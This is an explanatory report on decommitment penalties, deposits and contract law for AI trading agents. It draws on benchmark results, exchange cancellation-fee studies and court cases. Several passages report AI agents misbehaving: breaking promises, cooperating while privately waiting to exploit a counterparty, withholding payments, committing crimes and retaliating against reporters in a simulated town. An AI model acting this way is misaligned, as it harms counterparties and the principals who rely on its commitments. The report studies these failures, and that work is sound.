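- In a points contract, a player that reaches the goal gives the other an agreed share of its points.

Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. The table gives the averages. The last column covers only promises players made outside their contracts.

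| | Share of the highest possible joint score | Both players reached the goal | Promises broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Natural-language contract | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Code-enforced contract | 89% | 79% | 29% |

Results varied widely by model. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%, sometimes because it had run out of chips. Code-enforced contracts mainly helped the models that did badly without them. The share of games in which both players reached the goal rose from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B, from 44% to 80% for Qwen-3-235B and from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1. It changed by no more than four percentage points for the other three models.

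In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so nobody had to trust a promise. Code-enforced contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished by only six percentage points in this version, from 65% to 71%. This suggests that most of the benefit in the main version came from guaranteeing that later help would arrive.

The natural-language contracts failed because players who had them arranged less help beyond what the contract covered. The model that interpreted the contracts was accurate, with only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, and the contracts covered about as many squares as the code-enforced ones. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to arrange more help during the game. Those with natural-language contracts did so about half as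 often as those with code-enforced contracts. When they declined to trade, they gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code-enforced contracts.

Wyse and colleagues think the natural-language contracts made the models too confident that they had already arranged what they needed. Another possible cause is that players with code-enforced contracts had to approve a list of squares, which would make gaps easier to notice. A principal may want its agent to restate any agreement as a list of duties before signing, even if no program will enforce the agreement.

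Under code-enforced contracts, a player that could not supply a chip it had promised immediately scored zero for the whole game. A player that took the shortest route and kept its other chips would finish with 70 points, so it could lose 70 points over a single chip, even if its partner could easily have taken another route. In effect, these were full-commitment contracts with a fine that did not compensate the partner.

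The rule probably contributed little to the improvement. The shortest route takes six moves, each player had 14 chips of its own color, and most had promised only one or two of them, so only a very careless player would have run out. The program also moved the chips automatically, so players could not back out. CT-Bench is therefore better evidence for automatic performance than for large penalties, and it does not show how agents would behave if they could pay a moderate sum to keep a promised chip.

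The contracts helped the weaker player most. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, code-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. Stronger players rarely got something in return for their help. They got more under points contracts, which were often very one-sided, and GPT-4.1 got better terms when it could see how much its partner needed it. An agent that can bargain this way could negotiate a low decommitment penalty for its own principal and a high one for the counterparty.

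The experiment used older models than ContractSim did, and most of them played each board only once under each kind of contract. Each model also played only against itself, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent that keeps 99% of its promises plays against one that breaks 94%.

### What messages reveal about an agent's plans

Deposits make it less important to know whether an agent intends to perform its contract. Without a deposit, a counterparty may have to judge the agent's intent from what it writes. Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people on the set of games that includes the deposit game described earlier. They compared how well the players acted, reasoned and communicated, but their overall scores combine many games and so do not show how deposits changed behavior.

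In the hardest games, which involve hidden information, models built for long reasoning scored much higher on reasoning than on communication. Claude Opus 4.5 graded both from 0 to 100.

| Player | Reasoning | Communication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94 | 58 |
| GPT-5 pro | 92 | 67 |
| People | 78 | 85 |

The communication score depends partly on whether a player's messages match its actions, so a low score can reflect clumsiness as well as deceit. Xie and colleagues also warn that an agent may cooperate while its reasoning shows that it is waiting for a chance to exploit the other side. Friendly messages from a counterparty's agent, or even a few honored promises, are weak evidence that it will perform when more is at stake. In ContractSim, for example, some customers made five payments and withheld the sixth.

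### Sanctions that did not change the offender

A penalty after a breach deters an agent only if the agent considers it beforehand. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where such deterrence largely failed. The town's agents all ran on Grok models and could steal, assault one another and set fire to buildings. In some runs, a shared record blocked forbidden actions before they took effect. In others, the agents could commit crimes, and victims could report them and have the offender sanctioned.

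Blocking worked in every run because the program refused the action. Sanctions did not change the behavior of the agents that received them. In the study where victims could file reports from anywhere, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

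Better proof may have deterred some of the others. Victims proved 92% of their reports when they could use the shared record, compared with 42% when they had only witnesses. In four of five matched pairs of runs, the run with the record had fewer crimes, but five pairs is a small sample.

This is weak evidence about contracts. The researchers used only Grok, which they chose because it had been the most violent model in an earlier simulation. The main offender's prompt encouraged it to offend, and its crimes did not involve breaking deals. The researchers also designed the blocking system, although they registered their studies in advance and published their code. The ContractSim agents, by contrast, broke far fewer contracts when their prompts merely mentioned a possible loss of future business. An agent's response to penalties probably depends heavily on its instructions.

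If some agents ignore penalties, a market can still make sure the money goes to the victims. A $2,000 deposit paid to the buyer makes up for a $2,000 loss even if the seller's agent learns nothing from losing it. The principal who lost the money also has a reason to change the agent's instructions or stop using the agent. A sanction that falls only on the agent neither compensates the buyer nor gives the principal a reason to make these changes.

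Hyland-Wood and colleagues also divided the agents among three organizations and let one of them run the town. There were no crimes while that organization was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. A shared record that each organization checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in 10 runs.

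The agents did not protect themselves from the cheating host. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. A marketplace that holds deposits and rules on breaches while running its own trading agents would have a similar opportunity to cheat. Principals should check for this arrangement before sending an agent to a marketplace, because the agent may not react even when every ruling goes against it.

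## Observed practice: cancellation fees and deposits in automated markets

Trading programs have made and withdrawn commitments on stock exchanges for decades. Several exchanges and governments have charged fees for withdrawing too many, and economists have measured how trading changed after the fees were introduced.

On an exchange, a trader usually makes a commitment by placing a limit order, an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price or better. The exchange lists waiting orders in an order book. Traders can cancel an order until someone accepts it, after which the trade is binding. Cancelling an order therefore withdraws an offer, which is less serious than leaving a contract, but it raises some of the same problems because other traders plan around the offers they see.

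Most of the volume in displayed orders is never traded. *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* (2013), by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that only 3.2% to 3.7% of the volume in displayed orders for company stocks was traded in an average quarter. For exchange-traded products, such as index funds, the figure was about 0.2%. In early 2025, about 49% of cancellations in mid-sized US stocks came within a second of the order, according to the SEC's *Conditional Frequency*. For mid-sized exchange-traded products, the share was 66% in late 2025, according to SEC data.

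### Honest reasons to cancel

Many of these orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the difference between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread. Suppose a share is worth $100 and a market maker offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. It earns a cent on each ordinary trade. If news raises the value to $100.10 and a faster trader buys before the market maker can cancel, it loses nine cents, the profit from nine ordinary trades. A market maker that can cancel quickly can therefore offer everyone better prices.

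This also explains why so few orders for index funds lead to trades. The value of a fund changes whenever the price of any stock in it changes, so traders keep replacing their orders even when nobody is trading the fund itself.

If the penalty for cancelling should equal the loss that the cancellation causes others, it should be close to zero for most of these orders, because nobody was about to accept them and the next best offer is perhaps a cent away. The main burden falls on the exchange and other traders, whose computers have to process all the messages.

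### Orders placed to mislead

Some orders are meant to be cancelled from the start. Suppose a program has 10,000 shares to sell. It places several large orders to buy at slightly below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids by two cents a share. The program sells its shares to them for an extra €200 and cancels the orders to buy.

This is called spoofing. It differs from the insincere commitments described earlier, in which a buyer signed with ten shops to keep its options open. A spoofer has no use for the option. It profits because others believe its offers, and it would lose money if someone accepted them.

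The European regulator's definition of spoofing, quoted in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015), depends on what the trader intended when it placed the orders. Spoofing is hard to prove because a spoofer and a market maker that changes its mind may send the same messages. In 2014, Friederich and Payne knew of only three successful prosecutions of high-frequency trading firms.

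Regulators therefore looked for a rule that did not require them to prove intent, and several based theirs on the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders a firm places for each trade it makes.

### The Italian fee

Borsa Italiana, the Milan stock exchange, began charging for high ratios of orders to trades on April 2, 2012, at the request of the Italian regulator. It calculated each member firm's ratio daily and charged one euro cent for each order beyond 100 per trade, two cents beyond 500 and two and a half cents beyond 1,000. No firm paid more than €1,000 a day.

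A firm reaches the cap after 100,000 excess orders at one cent each, and can then send any number more without further charge. A firm that reached the cap every trading day would pay about €250,000 a year, which a large trading firm could presumably afford.

The ratio fell sharply anyway, from a daily average of between 30 and 200 orders per trade to 10 or less, according to a study by the regulator that Friederich and Payne describe. Only seven firms out of perhaps 90 had averaged more than 100 before the fee, and the exchange collected almost nothing from it afterwards. Friederich and Payne suspect that these few firms worried less about the fee than about what the regulator would do next if they ignored it. The Italian case is therefore poor evidence of how programs respond to a fee alone.

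Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from five other European countries, in the two months before and after the fee began. The table shows how the Italian stocks changed relative to the others.

| Measure | Change after the fee |
| --- | --- |
| Bid-ask spread | no significant change |
| Value on offer at the best prices | down about 20% |
| Value on offer at the five best prices | down about 30% |
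| How far prices moved over a run of trades | up about 45% |
| Value of shares traded | down about 10% |

A small investor would hardly have noticed, because the best price was as good as before. A pension fund selling a large block would have found buy orders for fewer shares, so its sale would have pushed the price down further. For the larger companies, the value of orders at the best prices fell by about 40%.

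The missing orders were probably not mostly spoofing, because trades moved prices more after the fee than before. Fake orders vanish when someone tries to trade with them, so losing them would not have had this effect. The orders did not simply move to a rival exchange either. Friederich and Payne found that the value on offer fell by nearly as much across the combined order books of all the main exchanges. The most likely explanation is that the fee mainly affected market makers, which sent more than 80% of all high-frequency orders in Swedish data.

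The damage may have been temporary. Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, compared about 100 Italian stocks with 120 German ones from 2011 to 2013 and found that the fee had no effect on large stocks' spreads, trading value or how much trades moved their prices. Trading value fell in a four-month window like Friederich and Payne's, but the effect disappeared over longer periods. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Capelle-Blancard did not measure the value on offer in the order book, where Friederich and Payne found some of the largest changes. The eurozone debt crisis, which fell within the three years studied, could also have hidden a modest effect.

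### The same idea in other countries

Other exchanges and regulators charged for orders in different ways, with different results.

| Country | What was charged | Orders sent | Trading conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | orders beyond 100 per trade | fell sharply | less on offer, at least for a time |
| Canada | every message | fell about 30% | spreads rose 9% |
| Norway | short-lived orders beyond 70 per trade | fell among heavy users | no worse |
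| India, all orders | high ratios | fell | improved |
| India, some orders | high ratios | little effect | little effect |

In April 2012, Canada's regulator began charging for every message (an order, change or cancellation) to recover part of its costs, not to discourage cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, report that the charge was about 22 cents per thousand messages. Traders could not know the rate beforehand, because each firm's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent that month. Malinova and colleagues believe this uncertainty helps explain why such a small charge had a large effect.

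A program may make fewer offers if it has no information about what withdrawing from a contract will cost. A decommitment penalty avoids this problem because both sides have the amount in advance.

The cost of the change also fell partly on people who had sent few messages. With market makers updating their prices less often, institutions paid wider spreads. Small investors paid about the same as before when they accepted someone else's offer, but did worse on offers of their own. (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, report that a later version of the Canadian study found higher costs for small investors too.)

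The Oslo exchange tried to charge only for withdrawals that did no good. From September 2012, a firm paid 0.05 kroner, less than a euro cent, for each order beyond 70 per trade in a month. The exchange did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved the price or the amount on offer. If a market maker raised both its offer to buy and its offer to sell by a cent, only the change to the offer to sell could count towards the limit, because a higher offer to buy is better for sellers.

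Jørgensen and colleagues found that firms with high ratios reduced them, and that spreads and the amounts on offer did not get worse, which they credit to the exemptions. They also contrast Oslo with a 15% rise in Italian spreads, but the final version of Friederich and Payne's paper reports no significant rise. Much of the improvement in Oslo's market came before the fee started. The average ratio fell from 24.4 in the autumn of 2011 to 17.3 the next spring, and was 16.7 in the first three months of the fee. The evidence that the fee did no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped.

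Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2022), in *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, studied two Indian fees. The fee that covered all orders reduced the order-to-trade ratio and made trading cheaper, while the one that covered only some orders had little effect. This suggests that Oslo's fee may have been harmless because it exempted nearly everything.

But Italy's fee also covered all orders, and the market there got worse. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute India's improvement to traders losing less when better-informed traders accept their offers. The effect of a cancellation fee may depend on who is cancelling. If most cancellations come from market makers protecting themselves, a fee makes their offers worse, but if most come from fast traders who profit at the expense of slower ones, it can help. An exchange would need to know which it has before choosing a fee, and it can't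 learn that from the ratio.

India's regulator, SEBI, has since widened its exemptions to include orders for stock options priced within 40% of the last trade, or within 20 rupees if that is more. The change took effect in April 2026, according to *Order-to-Trade-Ratio*, a list of exchange circulars.

### Taxes, ratios and surveillance

France introduced a tax on high-frequency trading in August 2012, at the same time as a general tax on share transactions. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the two taxes by comparing French trading before and after that date.

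In 2013, Italy added its own tax on cancelled and changed orders. According to Capelle-Blancard, it applied when these made up more than 60% of a trader's activity in a security on one day. The rate was 0.02% of the orders' value, or €2 on a €10,000 order, while the exchange's fee on the same order was at most two and a half cents. Even so, Capelle-Blancard found no lasting effect on liquidity from Italy's new taxes as a whole, although off-exchange trading, which the government taxed more heavily, fell substantially.

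EU law now requires exchanges to monitor each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions and limit it where appropriate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) prescribes how to count orders but sets no fee. An exchange must calculate each member's ratio for every security at least once per trading session. Changing an order counts as two messages, a cancellation and a new order, and changing a two-sided quote counts as four. A market maker that posts one two-sided quote, changes it 25 times and makes a single trade has sent 102 messages by this method.

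Two details of the EU rule would be useful in a market for AI agents. The exchange does not count cancellations that follow a lost connection or the use of a kill function, an emergency stop that withdraws a firm's orders. A principal should not have to hesitate to stop a malfunctioning agent because of the cancellation fees. (Someone would have to check that the emergencies were real.)

The exchange must calculate the ratio by volume as well as by number. This matters for spoofing because a spoofer may need only a few large orders. A program that sells 10,000 shares with the help of one fake order for 500,000 sends only three messages for its one trade, so it would have stayed under both Milan's limit of 100 and Oslo's limit of 70. By volume, it offers at least 51 times what it trades. In Oslo, the fake order would not have counted if it had stayed in the book for more than a second. Fees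 on the number of orders fall mostly on firms that make many small honest offers.

China relies more on surveillance. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, explain that Chinese exchanges watch closely for programs that cancel a large share of their orders or send them in rapid bursts. Fast traders there tend to accept other people's offers instead of making their own. Guo and colleagues also attribute this to a rule that generally prevents investors from reselling shares on the day they buy them, so the effect of the surveillance alone is unclear. But the pattern fits the results from Italy and Canada, because a program that finds it expensive to withdraw offers can wait to accept someone else's instead.

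These charges go to the exchange, the regulator or the state, so they don't compensate anyone for a withdrawn offer, and the first hundred or so orders per trade are often free. They are closer to a congestion charge than to a decommitment penalty, and Jørgensen and colleagues make the same comparison with road traffic. The studies therefore cannot show how well a penalty paid to the other side would work, but they do give a reason to charge for leaving a signed contract and to be much more careful about charging for withdrawing an offer that nobody has accepted.

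### Deposits that a program can take

Most experience with deposits that software takes away automatically comes from blockchains. On Ethereum, one of the largest, each validator (a computer that confirms transactions) has a deposit of at least 32 ether, the network's currency. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger loses part of its deposit and is removed from the network. Anyone can submit the two signatures as proof, and the software then imposes both penalties.

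The program cannot distinguish an attack from a mistake, so Ethereum punishes both alike. An operator that runs the same validator on two machines, in case one fails, may sign twice by accident, and several operators have lost money this way. Customers in ContractSim likewise could not tell whether a missing delivery was deliberate or a mistake.

That is easier to defend on Ethereum than in ordinary trade. The two signatures are complete proof of the offence, and honest operators can avoid it by being careful, whereas a late delivery is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing and happens to careful suppliers too. A validator's lost deposit also goes to no particular victim, so its size is little help in deciding how large a deposit a supplier should post for its customer.

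### What the new agent standards provide

Developers have written separate standards for payment, identity and escrow in agents' deals, and Gatta and colleagues describe how they fit together. The oldest, x402, dates from May 2025. It lets a program pay for data, computing or another online service with digital currency as part of an ordinary web request. It does not set terms for leaving a deal, so an agent that has paid for the wrong data gets a refund only if the seller is willing to give one.

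ERC-8004, the registry whose ratings Xiong and colleagues found easy to fake, followed in August 2025. It can store identities, ratings and evidence about an agent, such as a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a particular program. Its designers deliberately left payments out. The registry can help a principal choose a counterparty, but it doesn't hold deposits or decide disputes.

ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, comes closest to a contract. A client pays for a job in advance, and a program holds the money. The provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the program pays the provider or refunds the client.

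*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more complete system, in which every agent has a known human principal and puts up a stake. Agents write the contracts for particular jobs, including budgets and deadlines, while people set the minimum stakes. Sandholm and Lesser advise the reverse, letting the parties choose their own penalties. A required minimum would stop two agents from agreeing on a stake too small to matter, but one minimum cannot suit every job. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents in an artificial economy, not a market with paying customers.

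An escrow like ERC-8183 protects the client's money but not the value of its deal. Suppose a client pays $100 into escrow for a job that is worth $140 to it and costs the provider $80. If the provider drops the job for a better one, the client gets its $100 back but loses the $40 it would have gained, and the provider pays nothing for leaving. If the client changes its mind, there is no agreed fee it can pay to leave, and it must hope that the evaluator rejects the work.

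Developers could add decommitment penalties to such an escrow fairly easily. The provider would deposit $40, which the program would pay to the client if the provider left. The client would not need a second deposit, because its money is already in escrow. If the client left before work began, the program could pay the provider its expected $20 profit and return the other $80 to the client. The evaluator would then only have to judge work that a provider claimed to have finished.

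## Legal record: who is bound by an agent's deal and which penalties courts enforce

Software can collect a decommitment penalty without a court's help, but the principal who paid it can still sue to get the money back. The result depends on whether the agent's deal was binding and whether the law allows the penalty.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

In the United States, the basic rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. West Virginia's version of section 14, *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes contracts that electronic agents make, including in New York.

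The 1999 act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and attributed the intention to contract to the person who programs and uses it. They had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw that later programs might learn from experience and expected courts to adapt.

Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of a standard restatement of American agency law, similarly considers today's AI agents to be instruments, not legal agents of their users or developers. The distinction matters when an agent exceeds its instructions. If an employee with a $10,000 limit signs for $15,000, the employer can sometimes escape the deal, and the seller can then sue the employee. If an AI agent is only an instrument, it has no authority of its own to exceed, and the seller can't sue it.

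Applying agency law to AI agents would not always free the principal from an unauthorized deal either. Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman warn in a 2026 paper, which Forkast describes, that a firm could become bound through ratification, which lets a principal adopt such a deal afterwards. A firm might ratify a deal simply by keeping the goods.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contract. If courts accepted this, a principal who told an agent to "find some parts at a good price" could deny the resulting contract and leave without paying a penalty, which would give principals a reason to keep their instructions vague.

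Courts have decided little so far. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled that when a shopper used Perplexity's AI browser on Amazon's site, the shopper, not Perplexity, accessed the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling concerns an anti-hacking law and that the court declined to set general rules for AI agents. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. According to ZwillGen, the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. New uniform legislation does not seem close, since none of the seven committees listed in the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) deals with AI agents.

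### When the agent does something unexpected

The best-known case on automated trades is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. A fault cut off the price data on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange's software began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the market had almost no orders. Its program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the normal price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

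B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Quoine could undo the trades on the ground of mistake only by showing that B2C2 knew the buyers were mistaken. Since programs had made the trades, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer knew, and found that he had not set the price to exploit such a mistake. One judge dissented, reasoning that any trader who saw these prices would have realized at once that something had gone wrong.

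The majority's approach suits a program that always does the same thing in the same situation. A language-model agent may agree to terms that nobody wrote or considered, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge a court could use to decide the question.

In 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracts for countries to use (UNCITRAL, 2025). The parties can agree on who a system's output is attributed to. If they don't, it is treated as the act of the person using the system, even if the result was unexpected. The drafters considered a rule for establishing what the user knew or intended, but left this to judges.

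An optional article releases the user if the user could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent told to buy 10 boxes orders 1,000 at the usual price, the seller probably has no reason to suspect an error, so the user must pay. If the agent offers $100,000 for a $10,000 batch of parts, the seller should suspect an error. The article therefore gives little protection to a user whose agent makes a bad deal that looks ordinary.

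The American act has a similar gap. It lets a person cancel an order they entered wrongly on an automated site that gave them no chance to correct it. This can help a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 10, but it does not cover one whose own agent makes the same error.

Businesses can agree on their own rules for handling unexpected actions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers four options. One releases the user automatically, one requires prompt notice, and one lets the user choose whether to keep the deal. Under the fourth, the user can object, but both sides must agree to the release.

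None of the four requires the released party to compensate the other. The draft also lets the parties define an unexpected action as one that deviates from the objectives the user set. A firm whose deal had turned out badly could then point to its own settings and try to leave for free. A decommitment penalty is the same whether or not the agent malfunctioned, so nobody has to investigate.

A firm can also be responsible for what its software says even when the software makes no contract. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

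### Which sums courts enforce

Even if the deal is binding, a court may refuse to enforce the sum a party owes for breaking it. American courts enforce a reasonable sum that the parties agreed on in advance, but not one large enough to be a punishment. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, whether the sum is reasonable depends on how it compares with the expected or actual loss and on how hard the loss is to prove. For sales of goods, section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets a similar test, which also depends on whether the victim has another adequate remedy.

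In the machine shop example, the buyer stood to lose $2,000 if the shop backed out. A penalty of $2,000 should be enforceable, but one of $6,000 probably isn't unless the buyer actually lost about that much. The Restatement's commentary treats even a sensible estimate as unenforceable if the sum is substantial and the breach clearly caused no loss, as when the buyer finds the same parts for less elsewhere.

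English courts allow more. Since Cavendish v Makdessi (2015), they refuse to enforce a sum only if it is out of all proportion to the victim's legitimate interest in performance, which can go beyond compensation. In that case, the seller of a stake in an advertising group had promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining installments of the price and have to sell his other shares cheaply. The UK Supreme Court upheld these terms. In a case decided at the same time, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free parking lot, although the overstay had caused the parking company no direct loss.

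| | United States | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the court compares the sum with | expected or actual loss | legitimate interest in performance |
| When the sum fails | it is unreasonably large | it is out of all proportion |
| $6,000 for a $2,000 loss | probably fails | may stand if the buyer had a wider interest |

The difference affects deposits that must exceed the victim's loss because some breaches can't be proved. An English court would accept the extra amount more readily than an American court would. In France, judges can reduce a sum that is plainly excessive or raise one that is absurdly small.

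### A price for leaving is different

In England, the penalty rule applies only to sums that a party owes for breaking a contract. Two of the judges in Makdessi explained the distinction. If a contract obliges a supplier to deliver and makes it pay $6,000 for failing to, the $6,000 may be a penalty. The sum cannot be a penalty if the contract requires the supplier to pay $6,000 when it doesn't deliver but never obliges it to deliver.

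A decommitment penalty can fit the second description, because a party that pays it has done what it agreed to do. Under this reading, English courts would not check whether the sum is too large.

American courts also accept a genuine choice between two ways to perform, but they look beyond the contract's wording. The Restatement's commentary says that parties may disguise a penalty as an alternative, and that the relative value of the two alternatives may decide whether the choice is genuine. A contract gives a shop no real choice if performing costs it $7,000 and leaving costs it $50,000.

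Courts have disagreed about whether early termination fees are penalties. In 2011, a California appeals court held that Sprint's early termination fees for mobile phones were unlawful penalties, and rejected the company's argument that paying the fee was another way to perform the contract. In 2012, Washington's Supreme Court decided that an internet provider's fee was the price of an alternative way to perform, so the penalty rule did not apply. Australia's highest court held the same year that the country's penalty rule can apply even when nobody has broken a contract.

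Agents that trade across borders are safest with contracts that satisfy both approaches. The contract should state that each party may perform or pay, set a deadline for choosing, and set a price close to the other side's expected loss. Fees that rise as the delivery date approaches are easier to defend than one large fee for the whole period. Zhang explains the rise by the seller's growing investment. Calling the sum a "penalty" in the contract would be unwise, although courts look past labels.

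An agent that stops delivering has broken the contract rather than used its option to leave, so the ordinary penalty rule applies to any sum it owes for the breach. The contract therefore needs a separate term for leaving without notice, which is how most of the agents in ContractSim left.

Exempting exit prices from the penalty rule also has a drawback. If courts don't check their size, only competition law is likely to stop two signers from setting an exit price too high at a newcomer's expense, as in the earlier example.

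### When software has already taken the deposit

A seller cannot always keep a deposit when the buyer backs out. Suppose a buyer puts down $2,000 on a $10,000 order and then cancels. If the contract has no valid term fixing damages, section 2-718 lets the seller keep 20% of the contract's value or $500, whichever is smaller. The seller must return the other $1,500 unless it proves a larger loss. A term that fixes the damages for backing out is therefore useful even when there is a deposit.

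A program that holds the deposit can pay it out without applying any of these rules. The party that lost the money then has to sue to get it back, whereas with an ordinary penalty clause the party demanding the money has to go to court. Winning may be worth little if the recipient is anonymous or in another country. Automatic payment protects well against debtors who refuse to pay, but it also weakens the legal protection against excessive penalties.

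### Consumers who can leave for nothing

EU law sets what a consumer must pay to back out of many online purchases. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer can usually withdraw within 14 days of receiving goods, or of signing a contract for services, without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The consumer may have to pay for return postage and for any loss of value from using the goods more than needed to inspect them. A contract cannot take this right away.

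Since June 19, 2026, sellers that make such contracts through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function. The consumer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the seller acknowledges it. An agent can complete the consumer's steps in seconds, which removes the effort that used to discourage people from returning things.

Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a €1,000 laptop becomes €60 cheaper during the withdrawal period. Returning it costs the buyer €10, and taking it back costs the seller €40. If the price falls, the buyer's agent orders a second laptop for €940 and returns the first. The buyer saves €50 and the seller loses €100. The buyer ends up with the same model, so the €50 that the return cost them both is wasted.

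If 3% of buyers do this, it costs the seller an average of €1 per customer. If every buyer has an agent that does it, the average is about €33. A seller that adds this cost to the price charges each buyer about €33 for an option worth about €17 to them.

The seller could avoid the waste by offering the buyer €55 to keep the first laptop. Both would be better off than with a return, but every agent would then have a reason to threaten a return. In a similar German case, a man asked a mattress seller to refund about €33 because he had found a cheaper offer, and withdrew from the purchase when the seller refused. The Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2016, holding that a consumer's reasons for withdrawing generally do not matter, except in extreme cases such as a wish to harm the seller.

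The right also lets an agent make the insincere commitments described earlier for free. An agent that orders from ten shops and withdraws from nine of the orders before anything ships pays no postage on those nine. A court might treat such mass ordering as an abuse, but the German ruling suggests that a seller would have to prove something close to malice. Sellers can refuse further orders from customers who do this, as long as they recognize the customers who return under new names.

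The right does not cover made-to-order goods, hotel rooms for particular dates, car rental or concert tickets, among other things, so their sellers can still charge cancellation fees, subject to EU rules on unfair terms. Businesses have no such right when they buy. The US has no general right to withdraw from online purchases, so shoppers there depend mostly on the seller's return policy.

In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act and a directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither is law yet. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposed act would protect consumers who use AI agents. A small charge for repeated withdrawals would reduce the waste in the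 laptop example, but it would also fall on people whose agents had made honest mistakes.

### Who pays when an agent disobeys

If a principal tells its agent to keep a contract and the agent breaks it anyway, the principal normally has to pay the counterparty. Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to perform. This seems right, since the counterparty could not see the instructions and had no control over the agent.

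The principal may then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the model law leaves such claims to other rules. Software contracts often limit the developer's liability to the fees the customer has paid. A principal that paid $240 for a year's subscription and lost $2,000 from the breach might recover only $240.

Recent legislation helps only a little. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers and users of an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle how they should divide the loss. A revised EU product liability law covers software that goes on the market after December 8, 2026. It applies to injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a principal whose only loss is a bad bargain cannot recover under it.

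A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The developer can often do more than the user to prevent such failures. But a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the user authorized, so if developers always paid, a user who regretted a purchase could claim that the agent had disobeyed. The user could also keep the profit from a breach that turned out well and make the developer cover the loss from one that didn't.

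A fairer rule would place the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. The evidence would be a record of the principal's instructions, kept so that the principal cannot change it afterwards.

| What went wrong | Who should bear the loss |
| --- | --- |
| The principal's instructions were vague, or allowed the breach | Principal |
| The agent broke a clear, recorded instruction | Developer |
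| The marketplace recorded or carried out the deal wrongly | Platform |
| The counterparty deliberately misled the agent | Counterparty |

Some failures will fit more than one row, and a principal who chose an unsuitable agent should probably share the loss. Platforms can set some of the rules for who bears losses in their terms. One option in Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's draft makes a party that uses an unapproved system cover the other side's losses.

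A fixed exit price also makes the developer's share easier to insure. If an agent can leave any contract for at most $2,000, its developer can estimate how often that will happen and include the cost in its subscription fee. A promise to cover whatever damages a court might award would be much harder to price.

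## Adversarial analysis: how penalties hold up against capable optimizers

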